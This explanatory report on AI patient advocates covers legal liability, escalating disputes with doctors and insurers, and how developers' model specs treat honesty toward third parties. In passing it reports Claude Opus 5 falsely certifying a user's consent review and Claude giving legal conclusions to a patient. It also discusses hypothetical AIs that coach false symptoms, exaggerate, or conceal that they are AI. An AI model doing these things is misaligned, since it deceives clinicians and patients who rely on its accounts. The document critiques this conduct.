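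### Appeal letters and the practice of law

States also restrict who can practice law, and most count legal advice about a person's own case as practicing law. These restrictions probably don't prevent an AI from helping with an ordinary insurance appeal, since federal rules for employer plans and Medicare let people who aren't lawyers represent patients. The risk of breaking state law increases when the AI tells a patient whether to sue, or which debt-collection laws a hospital has broken, as Claude did for Walter Kerr.

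Texas faced this question with legal software in 1999, when a federal judge banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer as unlicensed practice of law. The legislature responded by exempting software that clearly states it isn't a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then threw out the ban.

The main American precedent on AI legal services concerns deceptive advertising rather than licensing. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission charged DoNotPay with deceptive advertising for calling its service "the world's first robot lawyer." The company sold help with tasks such as contesting parking tickets and, according to the FTC, had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement that became final in 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop making such claims without evidence.

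The case means that a company advertising that its AI appeals "like an expert" should have tested it against experts, and one that advertises a success rate should know what happened to its customers' appeals. It doesn't prohibit AI from writing legal letters. The case would help a patient who lost an appeal less, because the FTC didn't have to prove that a real lawyer would have gotten anyone a better result. A $193,000 payment would also do little to deter a large company.

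An opponent may also sue. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT practiced law without a license by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. The insurer wants OpenAI to pay for the trouble this caused. If courts accept that theory, insurers could try to recover the cost of responding to baseless appeals from AI companies. That might discourage fabricated citations, but it might also make AI companies afraid to contest denials that are wrong.

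Lawyers who use AI remain responsible for its work. Carolino reports that a new California law bars them from delegating the practice of law to generative AI but lets them use it for assistance. A legal aid lawyer there could have an AI draft Dana's appeal, as long as the lawyer used her own judgment about its contents.

### When a doctor gives way

The standard of care doesn't change because a patient brings a chatbot's opinion to an appointment. If a doctor prescribes a drug that no competent doctor would have prescribed, the AI's recommendation is no defense. The patient's consent doesn't excuse him either, because it covers only the risks he explained to her, not his carelessness in offering the drug.

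A doctor has a better defense if the patient misled him. He has to make reasonable decisions based on what he knows, including what the patient tells him. If an AI advocate coached a woman to report numbness she didn't have, and the unnecessary treatment that followed injured her, much of the blame would shift from the doctor to her and perhaps to the AI's provider.

The company that provides the AI advocate would probably argue that the doctor made the decision. Courts accept a similar argument from drug companies, which generally have to warn doctors, rather than each patient, about a drug's risks. But an AI advocate is designed to persuade doctors, so the company could hardly argue that its influence on the doctor was unforeseeable.

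The patient would still need to show that the AI's request made a difference. The experiment by Kravitz and colleagues gives a rough idea of how hard this would be. If *p* is the share of patients who get a drug after requesting it and *q* is the share who get it without asking, the chance that the request caused a given prescription is about:

(*p* − *q*) / *p*

Among actors portraying symptoms of adjustment disorder, 55 percent got an antidepressant after asking for a brand and 10 percent got one without asking, so the chance that the request caused the prescription is 82 percent. Among those portraying major depression, the figures were 53 and 31 percent, so the chance is 42 percent. By this measure, a patient could prove that the request caused the prescription when the drug probably wasn't appropriate, but not when many doctors would have prescribed it anyway. That result is sensible,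 but the formula assumes that asking never dissuades a doctor from prescribing, and a court would also want evidence about the particular doctor.

### When a doctor ignores a correct warning

Suppose a woman has a swollen calf, and her AI advocate messages her clinic to say she may have a blood clot and needs to be seen that day. Her doctor reads the message but does nothing, and the clot travels to her lung.

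The doctor isn't liable just because the AI was right. The woman has to prove that a competent doctor with the same information would have examined her, and she will normally need another doctor to testify to that. A court is unlikely to accept the chatbot's opinion as expert evidence. The message can still be important because it shows that the clinic knew about her swollen calf and when it knew. Without the message, the doctor might say that she never mentioned the swelling.

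The message could also help the doctor. If he replied that he had considered a clot and explained why he thought it unlikely, his reply would be evidence of careful reasoning, even though he turned out to be wrong. A clinic that invites patients to send messages but never reads them would be in a worse position.

How far a doctor should go to check a warning depends partly on the expense and risk of checking. In 1974, Washington's supreme court held two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although doctors didn't normally test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and the disease had damaged her sight. Most courts have been less willing to overrule doctors' customary practice. But an AI's warning about a particular patient gives a doctor more reason to do a cheap test than a general rule about her age group does. It wouldn't justify a risky biopsy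 for a disease she almost certainly doesn't have.

A doctor's carelessness may not have changed the outcome. Suppose a patient with cancer would have had a 40 percent chance of survival if her doctor had followed up on the AI's warning, but had a 15 percent chance after the delay. If she dies, her family recovers nothing under the traditional rule, because she would probably have died even if the doctor had followed up. California follows that rule. Some states, including Massachusetts, compensate patients for the lost chance of survival, which here is 25 percentage points.

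Doctors might respond to this risk by ordering whatever tests a patient's AI suggests, but they could also be liable for injuries that unnecessary tests and treatments cause.

### When an insurer refuses to pay

Even when a doctor agrees that a patient needs treatment, an insurer may refuse to pay for it. The classic case is *Wickline v. State* (1986). In 1977, Lois Wickline had surgery for a blocked artery that supplied her legs. After complications, her surgeon asked Medi-Cal, California's public insurance program, to pay for eight more days in the hospital. Medi-Cal approved four. Her doctors sent her home after those four days without asking for more. Her condition got worse, and surgeons had to amputate her leg.

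Wickline sued the state but not her doctors. A jury sided with her, but a California appeals court reversed the verdict because the doctors had made the decision to discharge her. The court wrote that a doctor who "complies without protest" with a payer's limits, against his medical judgment, can't avoid responsibility for his patient. It added that a payer could be liable too, for example if it unreasonably ignored appeals on the patient's behalf.

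*Wickline* is limited authority on doctors' liability. No doctor was a defendant, so the court didn't need to decide what the doctors owed the patient, and those who testified thought the discharge met the standard of care. In 1990, another California appeals court criticized a broad reading of *Wickline* and held that an insurer's refusal to pay could be a substantial cause of a patient's death even if the patient's doctor could have appealed.

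Dana's neurologist has no duty to protest the denial of her injections while he thinks she should wait. If he later decides she needs them, he should tell the insurer. Her chatbot can make this easier by drafting a letter for him to correct and sign. The letter would also be a record that he knew about the denial and had a simple way to contest it, which could count against him if he ignored the letter and she came to serious harm.

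Patients with employer plans have a particular reason to focus their claims on the doctor. Federal law generally lets them recover the cost of a denied treatment from the plan, but not damages for an injury the denial caused.

### What terms of service can disclaim

OpenAI's terms have made users bear the risk of relying on ChatGPT's answers and capped the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid over the previous year, whichever is more. American courts often enforce such limits when the loss is purely financial, so Dana might recover very little for a missed deadline.

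The limits are less likely to hold when someone is physically injured. Courts generally don't let a manufacturer use fine print to escape liability when its defective product injures a consumer. California law also voids contract terms that excuse fraud or deliberate harm. In 1963, the state's supreme court refused to enforce a form in which a patient gave up the right to sue a hospital for negligence. But a court might see an AI adviser as less essential than a hospital, especially if the patient was using it for free.

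Terms also can't bind people who never agreed to them. The Iowa attorney general can sue regardless of what a user's contract says, and so can an insurer or doctor whom an AI advocate has harmed. If a user did agree, the terms may send her claim to a private arbitrator instead of a jury.

A disclaimer that a court won't enforce as a waiver can still serve as evidence that the company warned the user and that she took a risk by ignoring the warning. That evidence is less convincing when the product's behavior contradicts the disclaimer. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred people from using its services for tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Three months later, the company launched ChatGPT Health. A jury might reasonably give more weight to what ChatGPT told Winters about his symptoms than to terms he may never have read.

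### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has settled by law some questions that American courts are still deciding. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. Manufacturers can't exclude or limit this liability in their terms of service.

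The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a case excessively hard to prove, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its connection to her injury, was likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. This would help someone like Winters, who can't see how OpenAI trained its model to respond to symptoms.

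These rules might not help him show that he would have gone to a doctor, which is his main problem, because that depends on him and not on the technology. A court could also still reduce his damages if he was partly at fault. OpenAI might revive the argument about the mushroom encyclopedia, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. A court would then have to decide whether a chatbot's advice is information or part of how the software performs. The second answer seems better, since the software generates the advice for one person from the facts he gives it.

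The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a European patient whose AI advocate missed an appeal deadline would have to rely on national law, much as Dana would rely on her contract. It doesn't make doctors liable for their medical judgment either. If a doctor gave way to an AI's bad request, the patient could sue the doctor under national malpractice law and the AI's provider under the directive.

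Models released before the cutoff stay under the old rules, which date from 1985 and do not mention software. But a substantial modification can make an existing system count as a new product, and companies replace their models so often that most European patients will soon be using one the directive covers.

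## How an AI advocate should conduct a disagreement

An AI advocate can prevent some of these harms by raising a disagreement early, in a form that a busy doctor can answer. It can take six steps, from mildest to strongest.

| Step | When to take it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the reason | The doctor hasn't explained a decision | Indirect: open requests led to more thorough evaluations than requests for a brand |
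| Supply a missing fact | The doctor may not know something relevant | Indirect: doctors found patients' AI-written summaries useful |
| State a concern and its source | The answer doesn't deal with the risk | Tested on hospital staff, with mixed results |
| Request an alternative or a second opinion | Both sides understand each other and still disagree | Second opinions often change a diagnosis, but nobody has tested AI requests for them |
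| Go to patient relations or an ethics committee | Nobody answers, or the dispute is about values | One good trial of ethics consultations, none of patient relations |
| Complain or appeal formally | The earlier steps have failed, or a deadline is near | Success rates exist for insurance appeals, but complaints about doctors are only argued for |

An AI advocate should decide whether to escalate a disagreement based on the stakes, the urgency, its confidence, and whether the harm could be reversed. High stakes justify acting sooner, but they don't make the AI more likely to be right. An AI that sees a 10 percent chance of a stroke should tell the patient to call an ambulance, but it shouldn't tell anyone he is having one. A concern about an operation tomorrow morning justifies a phone call tonight, while a question about a drug the patient can safely take for another month can wait for his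 next appointment.

An AI advocate shouldn't take a disagreement to someone more senior just because the doctor said no. If the doctor's answer addresses the concern, the AI should explain that answer to the patient and ask whether they want to go further.

### A painkiller and a weak heart

Suppose that in June, while Dana's father, Martin, can still make his own decisions, an orthopedic clinic prescribes naproxen for his sore knee. American heart failure guidelines advise doctors to avoid such drugs where possible in patients whose hearts pump weakly, as Martin's does, because the drugs can make the body retain fluid. Martin has allowed his AI advocate to contact his clinics about his medicines. It already suspects what the clinic is missing, so it takes the first two steps in one message:

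> "Could you tell Martin why you chose naproxen over other painkillers? Your file may not mention that he has heart failure, so I've attached his cardiologist's letter from April. I'm an AI system writing for Martin, and he has read this message."

The doctor might reply that he knew about Martin's heart, that safer painkillers hadn't helped, and that he wants Martin to take a low dose for five days and weigh himself every morning. That is a good answer, and the AI should help Martin follow the plan.

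Suppose instead that nobody replies, and by Thursday Martin has gained three pounds. The AI takes the third step:

> "I'm concerned that naproxen is making Martin retain fluid. His home scale showed 181 pounds on Monday, before his first dose, and 184 this morning. Heart failure guidelines advise avoiding this type of drug where possible. I can't examine him, and there may be another explanation. Could a clinician call him today?"

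Heart failure clinics commonly tell patients to call if they gain more than two or three pounds in a day or five in a week. If Martin gains that much or gets more breathless, the AI should stop waiting for the orthopedic clinic and help him phone his heart failure clinic the same day. If he is struggling to breathe, it should tell him to call an ambulance.

If the orthopedic doctor calls back but doesn't address the weight gain, the AI can ask for another opinion:

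> "Thank you for calling Martin. He would still like to ask his cardiologist whether naproxen is safe for him. Is there another painkiller he could use in the meantime?"

If nobody responds to either message, the AI can try the clinic's patient relations office:

> "Martin has sent two messages about a possible side effect and hasn't heard from a clinician. Could you find someone who can answer him today?"

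An ethics committee couldn't help much here, because the dispute is about facts. It is better suited to disputes about values, like the one between the woman with advanced cancer and her doctors over whether a few more days of life were worth intensive care.

A formal complaint can wait until Martin is safe, and the AI should send one only if he wants it to. In the complaint, the AI should give the date of each message and ask why nobody answered. It shouldn't threaten to complain in its earlier messages, because a threat gives the doctor a reason to think about protecting himself instead of about Martin's heart.

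Direct evidence from human medicine supports two of these steps. In 2017, researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported on 286 patients whom other clinicians had referred there for a diagnosis. The clinic reached a distinctly different diagnosis for 21 percent and confirmed the original one for 12 percent. Most of the others got a more precise version of their original diagnosis. These were puzzling cases, so second opinions probably change a smaller share of ordinary diagnoses.

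In 2003, Schneiderman and colleagues published a randomized trial of ethics consultations for 551 intensive care patients whose treatment was in dispute. Consultations didn't change the death rate, but patients who died in the hospital spent less time there and on ventilators. Most families and staff found the consultations helpful. But a patient who wants more treatment might not consider a shorter stay a success, so her advocate should tell her how these consultations tend to turn out.

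### How junior staff challenge their seniors

Nurses and junior doctors often have to question people with more authority. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, a stranger claiming to be a doctor phoned hospital nurses and ordered them to give twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were about to give it when the researchers stopped them. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment with a familiar drug and let nurses talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose.

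Hospitals now teach staff to raise concerns in stages, a technique called graded assertiveness. One version has four stages: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A nurse might first ask whether the doctor meant to order a particular dose, then point out that it is above the maximum, then ask the doctor to stop, and finally refuse to give the dose and call for help.

TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork program that the US government released in 2006, teaches staff to say "I'm concerned," then "I'm uncomfortable," then "this is a safety issue." It also teaches the two-challenge rule from aviation. Someone who gets no adequate answer to a concern should raise it again and, if that fails, go to a supervisor. In a cockpit, the copilot can take over the controls after two failed challenges. An AI advocate cannot take over, so its equivalent is to contact someone else.

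The evidence that this training works is mixed. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught the two-challenge rule to 40 anesthesia trainees, who then challenged senior doctors more often and more clearly in simulated operations. But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practicing anesthesiologists to a workshop on speaking up or to a control group. The workshop did not significantly change whether they spoke up in a simulation.

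In the best-known study of patient outcomes, Neily and colleagues (2010) found that surgical deaths fell by 18 percent in a year at 74 American veterans' hospitals that had trained their teams, and by 7 percent at 34 that hadn't yet. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, and the training, which was related to TeamSTEPPS, also included briefings and checklists, so speaking up may account for only part of the difference.

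Much of this training is meant to overcome fear, but an AI advocate can send a tenth objection as easily as the first, so the two-challenge rule is more useful to it as a limit. Its second message should add new information, as Martin's weight did, and a third message to the same person is rarely worth sending unless the facts have changed. No published study appears to have tested whether doctors respond better to an AI that follows these rules, although the experiments in which difficult patients impaired trainees' diagnoses are a reason to expect that they would.

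### What AI developers want their models to owe other people

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document about how their models should behave. Neither company wrote its document for patient advocacy, but most AI advocates will run on a model from a company like these.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. It wants its models to serve what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following professional norms. Those affected would include a neurologist who receives a chatbot's letter.

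Users can explicitly override some of these protections. For example, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that controlling and communicating side effects is now a "user-level" principle. Users can't override "root-level" rules, which now put more emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking the law.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals more directly with people on the other side of a dispute. It distinguishes Claude's principals, including its users, from everyone else Claude encounters. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing their interests. Anthropic also expects Claude, like a conscientious professional, not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. In Dana's case, Claude should therefore tell her insurer the truth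 but needn't help it save money.

The two approaches differ most clearly in whether the patient can let the AI deceive someone else. Anthropic wants Claude to almost never deceive anyone it deals with, so Dana couldn't permit it to deceive her neurologist. OpenAI's ban on breaking the law should stop a model from helping her defraud her insurer. But a misleading message to a doctor might be legal, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A doctor who prescribes based on false information could seriously injure a patient, so honesty toward clinicians should be one of those limits.

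Neither company wants its model to put society's interests ahead of the user's on its own initiative, at least in ordinary cases. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A chatbot should therefore not quietly weaken Dana's appeal, even if it thought her injections were a poor use of other members' premiums.

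Both documents describe aims that the models don't always meet. OpenAI told users that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin notes. Claude Opus 5 falsely certified that the man who wanted a mobility scooter had reviewed the terms of his consent, which is the kind of deception Anthropic wants it to avoid.

### Three requests from a patient

**Exaggerating symptoms.** Dana thinks her neurologist doesn't take her seriously, so she asks her chatbot to write that she has migraines "almost every day." Her diary shows about twelve days a month. A model that follows either company's document should decline to write that, but it should also help her be taken seriously. If it is true, the model could write that she missed four days of teaching last month and spent two weekends in a dark room. The neurologist would learn more from specific facts like these than from "almost every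 day."

The chatbot shouldn't treat Dana with suspicion, though. Patients know their own pain better than anyone, and the AI usually has no way to check. If her diary listed twelve days and she said fifteen, it should ask about the difference, since she may have forgotten to record some attacks.

**Hiding that it is an AI.** Dana might worry, with some reason, that her neurologist will ignore a message if he knows a chatbot wrote it. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) cites a study from outside medicine in which people judged a conversation partner less cooperative when they thought the partner was using AI-generated replies, but more cooperative when the partner used them without their knowledge.

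If Dana reads a message the AI drafted, agrees with it and sends it herself, it is her message, and she doesn't need to mention the AI's help, just as she wouldn't need to mention her sister's. If the AI sends a message or makes a call by itself, it should say that it is an AI and whom it acts for. The recipient needs to know whether the AI can answer questions about a symptom only Dana can feel, and whether she has approved what it says.

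Patients expect the same honesty from clinics. Campos and colleagues describe a patient who had exchanged friendly messages about refills and personal matters with "Jennifer," a representative of her clinic. When the patient asked to say hello to Jennifer at her appointment, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot.

Suppose Dana has a history of depression and tells the chatbot not to mention it, because she fears her neurologist will blame her headaches on it. Some drugs that prevent migraines can worsen depression, so the neurologist needs to know about her history before prescribing one.

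OpenAI's example of confidentiality is much easier. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy in another conversation and now asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out. Her colleagues don't need to know about it, though a doctor choosing her medicines would. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and this seems to be one of them.

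The chatbot shouldn't disclose Dana's depression without her permission. It should explain to her why the depression matters and offer to tell the neurologist in a way that addresses her concern, for example by adding that her headaches began years before the depression. If she still refuses, the chatbot can ask the neurologist whether any of the drugs he is considering affect mood, which might lead him to ask her about it.

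An AI advocate can keep a patient's diagnosis private, but it can't write "no other conditions" on her clinician's intake form or ask for a drug that the hidden diagnosis makes dangerous. Either would use her right to privacy to mislead the person prescribing for her. No one has tested whether patients accept these compromises or just find a chatbot that asks fewer questions.

### When to disagree with the patient, and when to stop

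An AI advocate should disagree with its patient when she has misunderstood the evidence, when the doctor has a good point, or when what she wants to send would hurt her case. OpenAI's new Spec gives the example of a user who might later regret an angry email. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. Dana's chatbot could offer a calmer draft and point out that her neurologist has to sign the statement she needs. If she prefers the angry version, and it is true, she can send it.

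The AI should stop acting when the patient tells it to, when its permission runs out, or when it can't continue without deceiving someone. It should also stop once the dispute is over, even if it could find more to complain about. If a clinic asks it to phone instead of sending messages, it should normally comply. It shouldn't ask another agent to do what it isn't allowed to do itself. Mowshowitz says the new Spec also rules this out.

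If the AI stops pursuing a disagreement, it can leave the patient in trouble if she doesn't know the status of the dispute. The AI should give her copies of what it sent, tell her about any deadlines, and correct any mistakes it made. For example, if it told the orthopedic clinic that Martin had gained three pounds and then learned that he had weighed himself in his boots, it should tell the clinic.

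An AI advocate also shouldn't urge a patient to stop a prescribed treatment before a clinician has had a chance to answer. Martin may refuse naproxen whenever he likes, but the AI has to decide what to recommend while he waits. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right about the drug harming him, *W* the harm from continuing until a clinician answers, and *S* the harm from stopping a drug he needs. Stopping first does less harm on average only if:

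*pW* > (1 − *p*)*S*

If the AI is 80 percent likely to be right, *W* has to be more than a quarter of *S*. With an epilepsy drug, *S* could include a fatal seizure, so even a confident AI should usually find a clinician before suggesting any change. With naproxen, *S* may be no more than a sore knee, and the formula could favor skipping tonight's dose.

The rule still makes sense for naproxen because a pharmacist can often answer within minutes, which makes *W* small. The AI also may not know everything a drug is for, so its estimate of *S* could be badly wrong. It can tell Martin that a missed dose of a painkiller is usually harmless, help him call the pharmacist, and leave the choice to him. If he already has instructions from a clinician or the drug's leaflet to stop taking naproxen when a certain symptom appears, the AI should repeat them immediately.

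This rule rests on argument and has not been tested. A trial that let an AI tell some patients to stop their drugs would be hard to justify, but researchers could study patients who had already asked a chatbot about stopping and measure how quickly they reached a clinician.

### How clinicians want to hear from a patient's AI

In September 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). The American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected that portraying AI as smarter than physicians diminishes their expertise (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). An advocate that opened with Kennedy's claim would start an argument about status while Martin kept taking naproxen.

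Campos and colleagues, who are patient advocates, computer scientists and physicians, see AI as a third party in the relationship between patient and clinician. They say it can be a facilitator that helps the two talk or an "interrupter" that gets between them. Their examples of interruption include patients who diagnose a rash with a chatbot and never consult a professional, and health systems that use AI to replace conversations with staff.

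Hugo Campos kept AI from being a mere interrupter simply by emailing medical professionals to check its suggestions. His elderly father had a severe itchy rash, and the first dermatology appointment was months away. Campos gave three chatbots his father's records and photos of the rash. They pointed to a possible link with his father's kidney disease, and Campos drew up a plan that included a changed diet, moisturizer and steroid cream. The rash improved significantly within 10 days, though it might have done so anyway. Campos and colleagues present their framework as a basis for research and haven't tested it.

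*Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, a 2026 article by Xie, Liu and Liu in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, proposes a more detailed approach for clinics, with three layers.

First, developers should disclose where the AI's advice came from: the model and version, the data it used, the dates the data cover, and which of its claims are inferences rather than measurements. If a clinician can't find this out, she should treat the advice as something the patient reported and check any important claim herself. An AI advocate can supply most of these details without waiting for regulation. The advocate's message about Martin, for example, gave two weights, the days he recorded them, and the scale they came from, and it presented fluid retention only as a concern.

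The second layer sorts advice by risk. Clinicians can discuss lifestyle tips as usual. A clinician should review advice about diagnoses or medicines. If it conflicts with her judgment, she should record what the AI claimed, why she accepted or rejected it, any relevant patient preferences, and what she and the patient agreed to do. Warnings of immediate danger, such as those about heart symptoms or suicidal thoughts, should go straight to the clinic's emergency procedures.

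The third layer assigns responsibility. Developers answer for how the AI works, institutions for having a process, and clinicians for reasonable checks on advice they know about. Xie and colleagues give the example of a patient with chronic kidney disease whose AI recommends frequent use of over-the-counter NSAIDs (painkillers such as naproxen). The doctor isn't responsible for the AI's reasoning, but she should check the patient's kidney function, explain the danger and offer something safer. Xie and colleagues also want clinicians to learn to turn an "AI versus clinician" argument into a discussion of evidence, risks and the patient's values.

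Xie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework as a clinical protocol. Its main practical weakness is that it depends on patients' AIs labeling their messages honestly. If every AI labeled its messages safety-critical, staff would have to sort them all again. Xie and colleagues suggest measuring how long clinicians spend documenting AI advice, which would help show whether the system saves time or adds paperwork.

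Jordan Dale, chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, prefers patients to walk him through what they asked the AI and what they told it, according to *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026). In some cases where the AI had suggested a different diagnosis, he found that the patient had left medicines off the list. This is one doctor's preference rather than a hospital policy, and no trial has compared it with reading a summary. But it could catch omissions like those that made the chatbot much less reliable in the worked example about Dana's painkillers.

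Sharing the whole chat could also reveal things the doctor doesn't need, such as Dana's money worries or her opinion of him. Her chatbot could instead prepare an extract for her to approve. The extract should include her questions word for word, because a summary of the answers would hide what Dale is looking for.

Clinics that welcome these messages may give more attention to the patients who send them. Xie and colleagues warn of an "attention gradient," in which people with detailed AI summaries get longer discussions than those without. They suggest giving every patient a standard form before the visit, with staff or an interpreter to help fill it in, and prioritizing patients by how ill they are. A man who had gained three pounds on naproxen could then get the same phone call whether or not he had an AI to ask for it.
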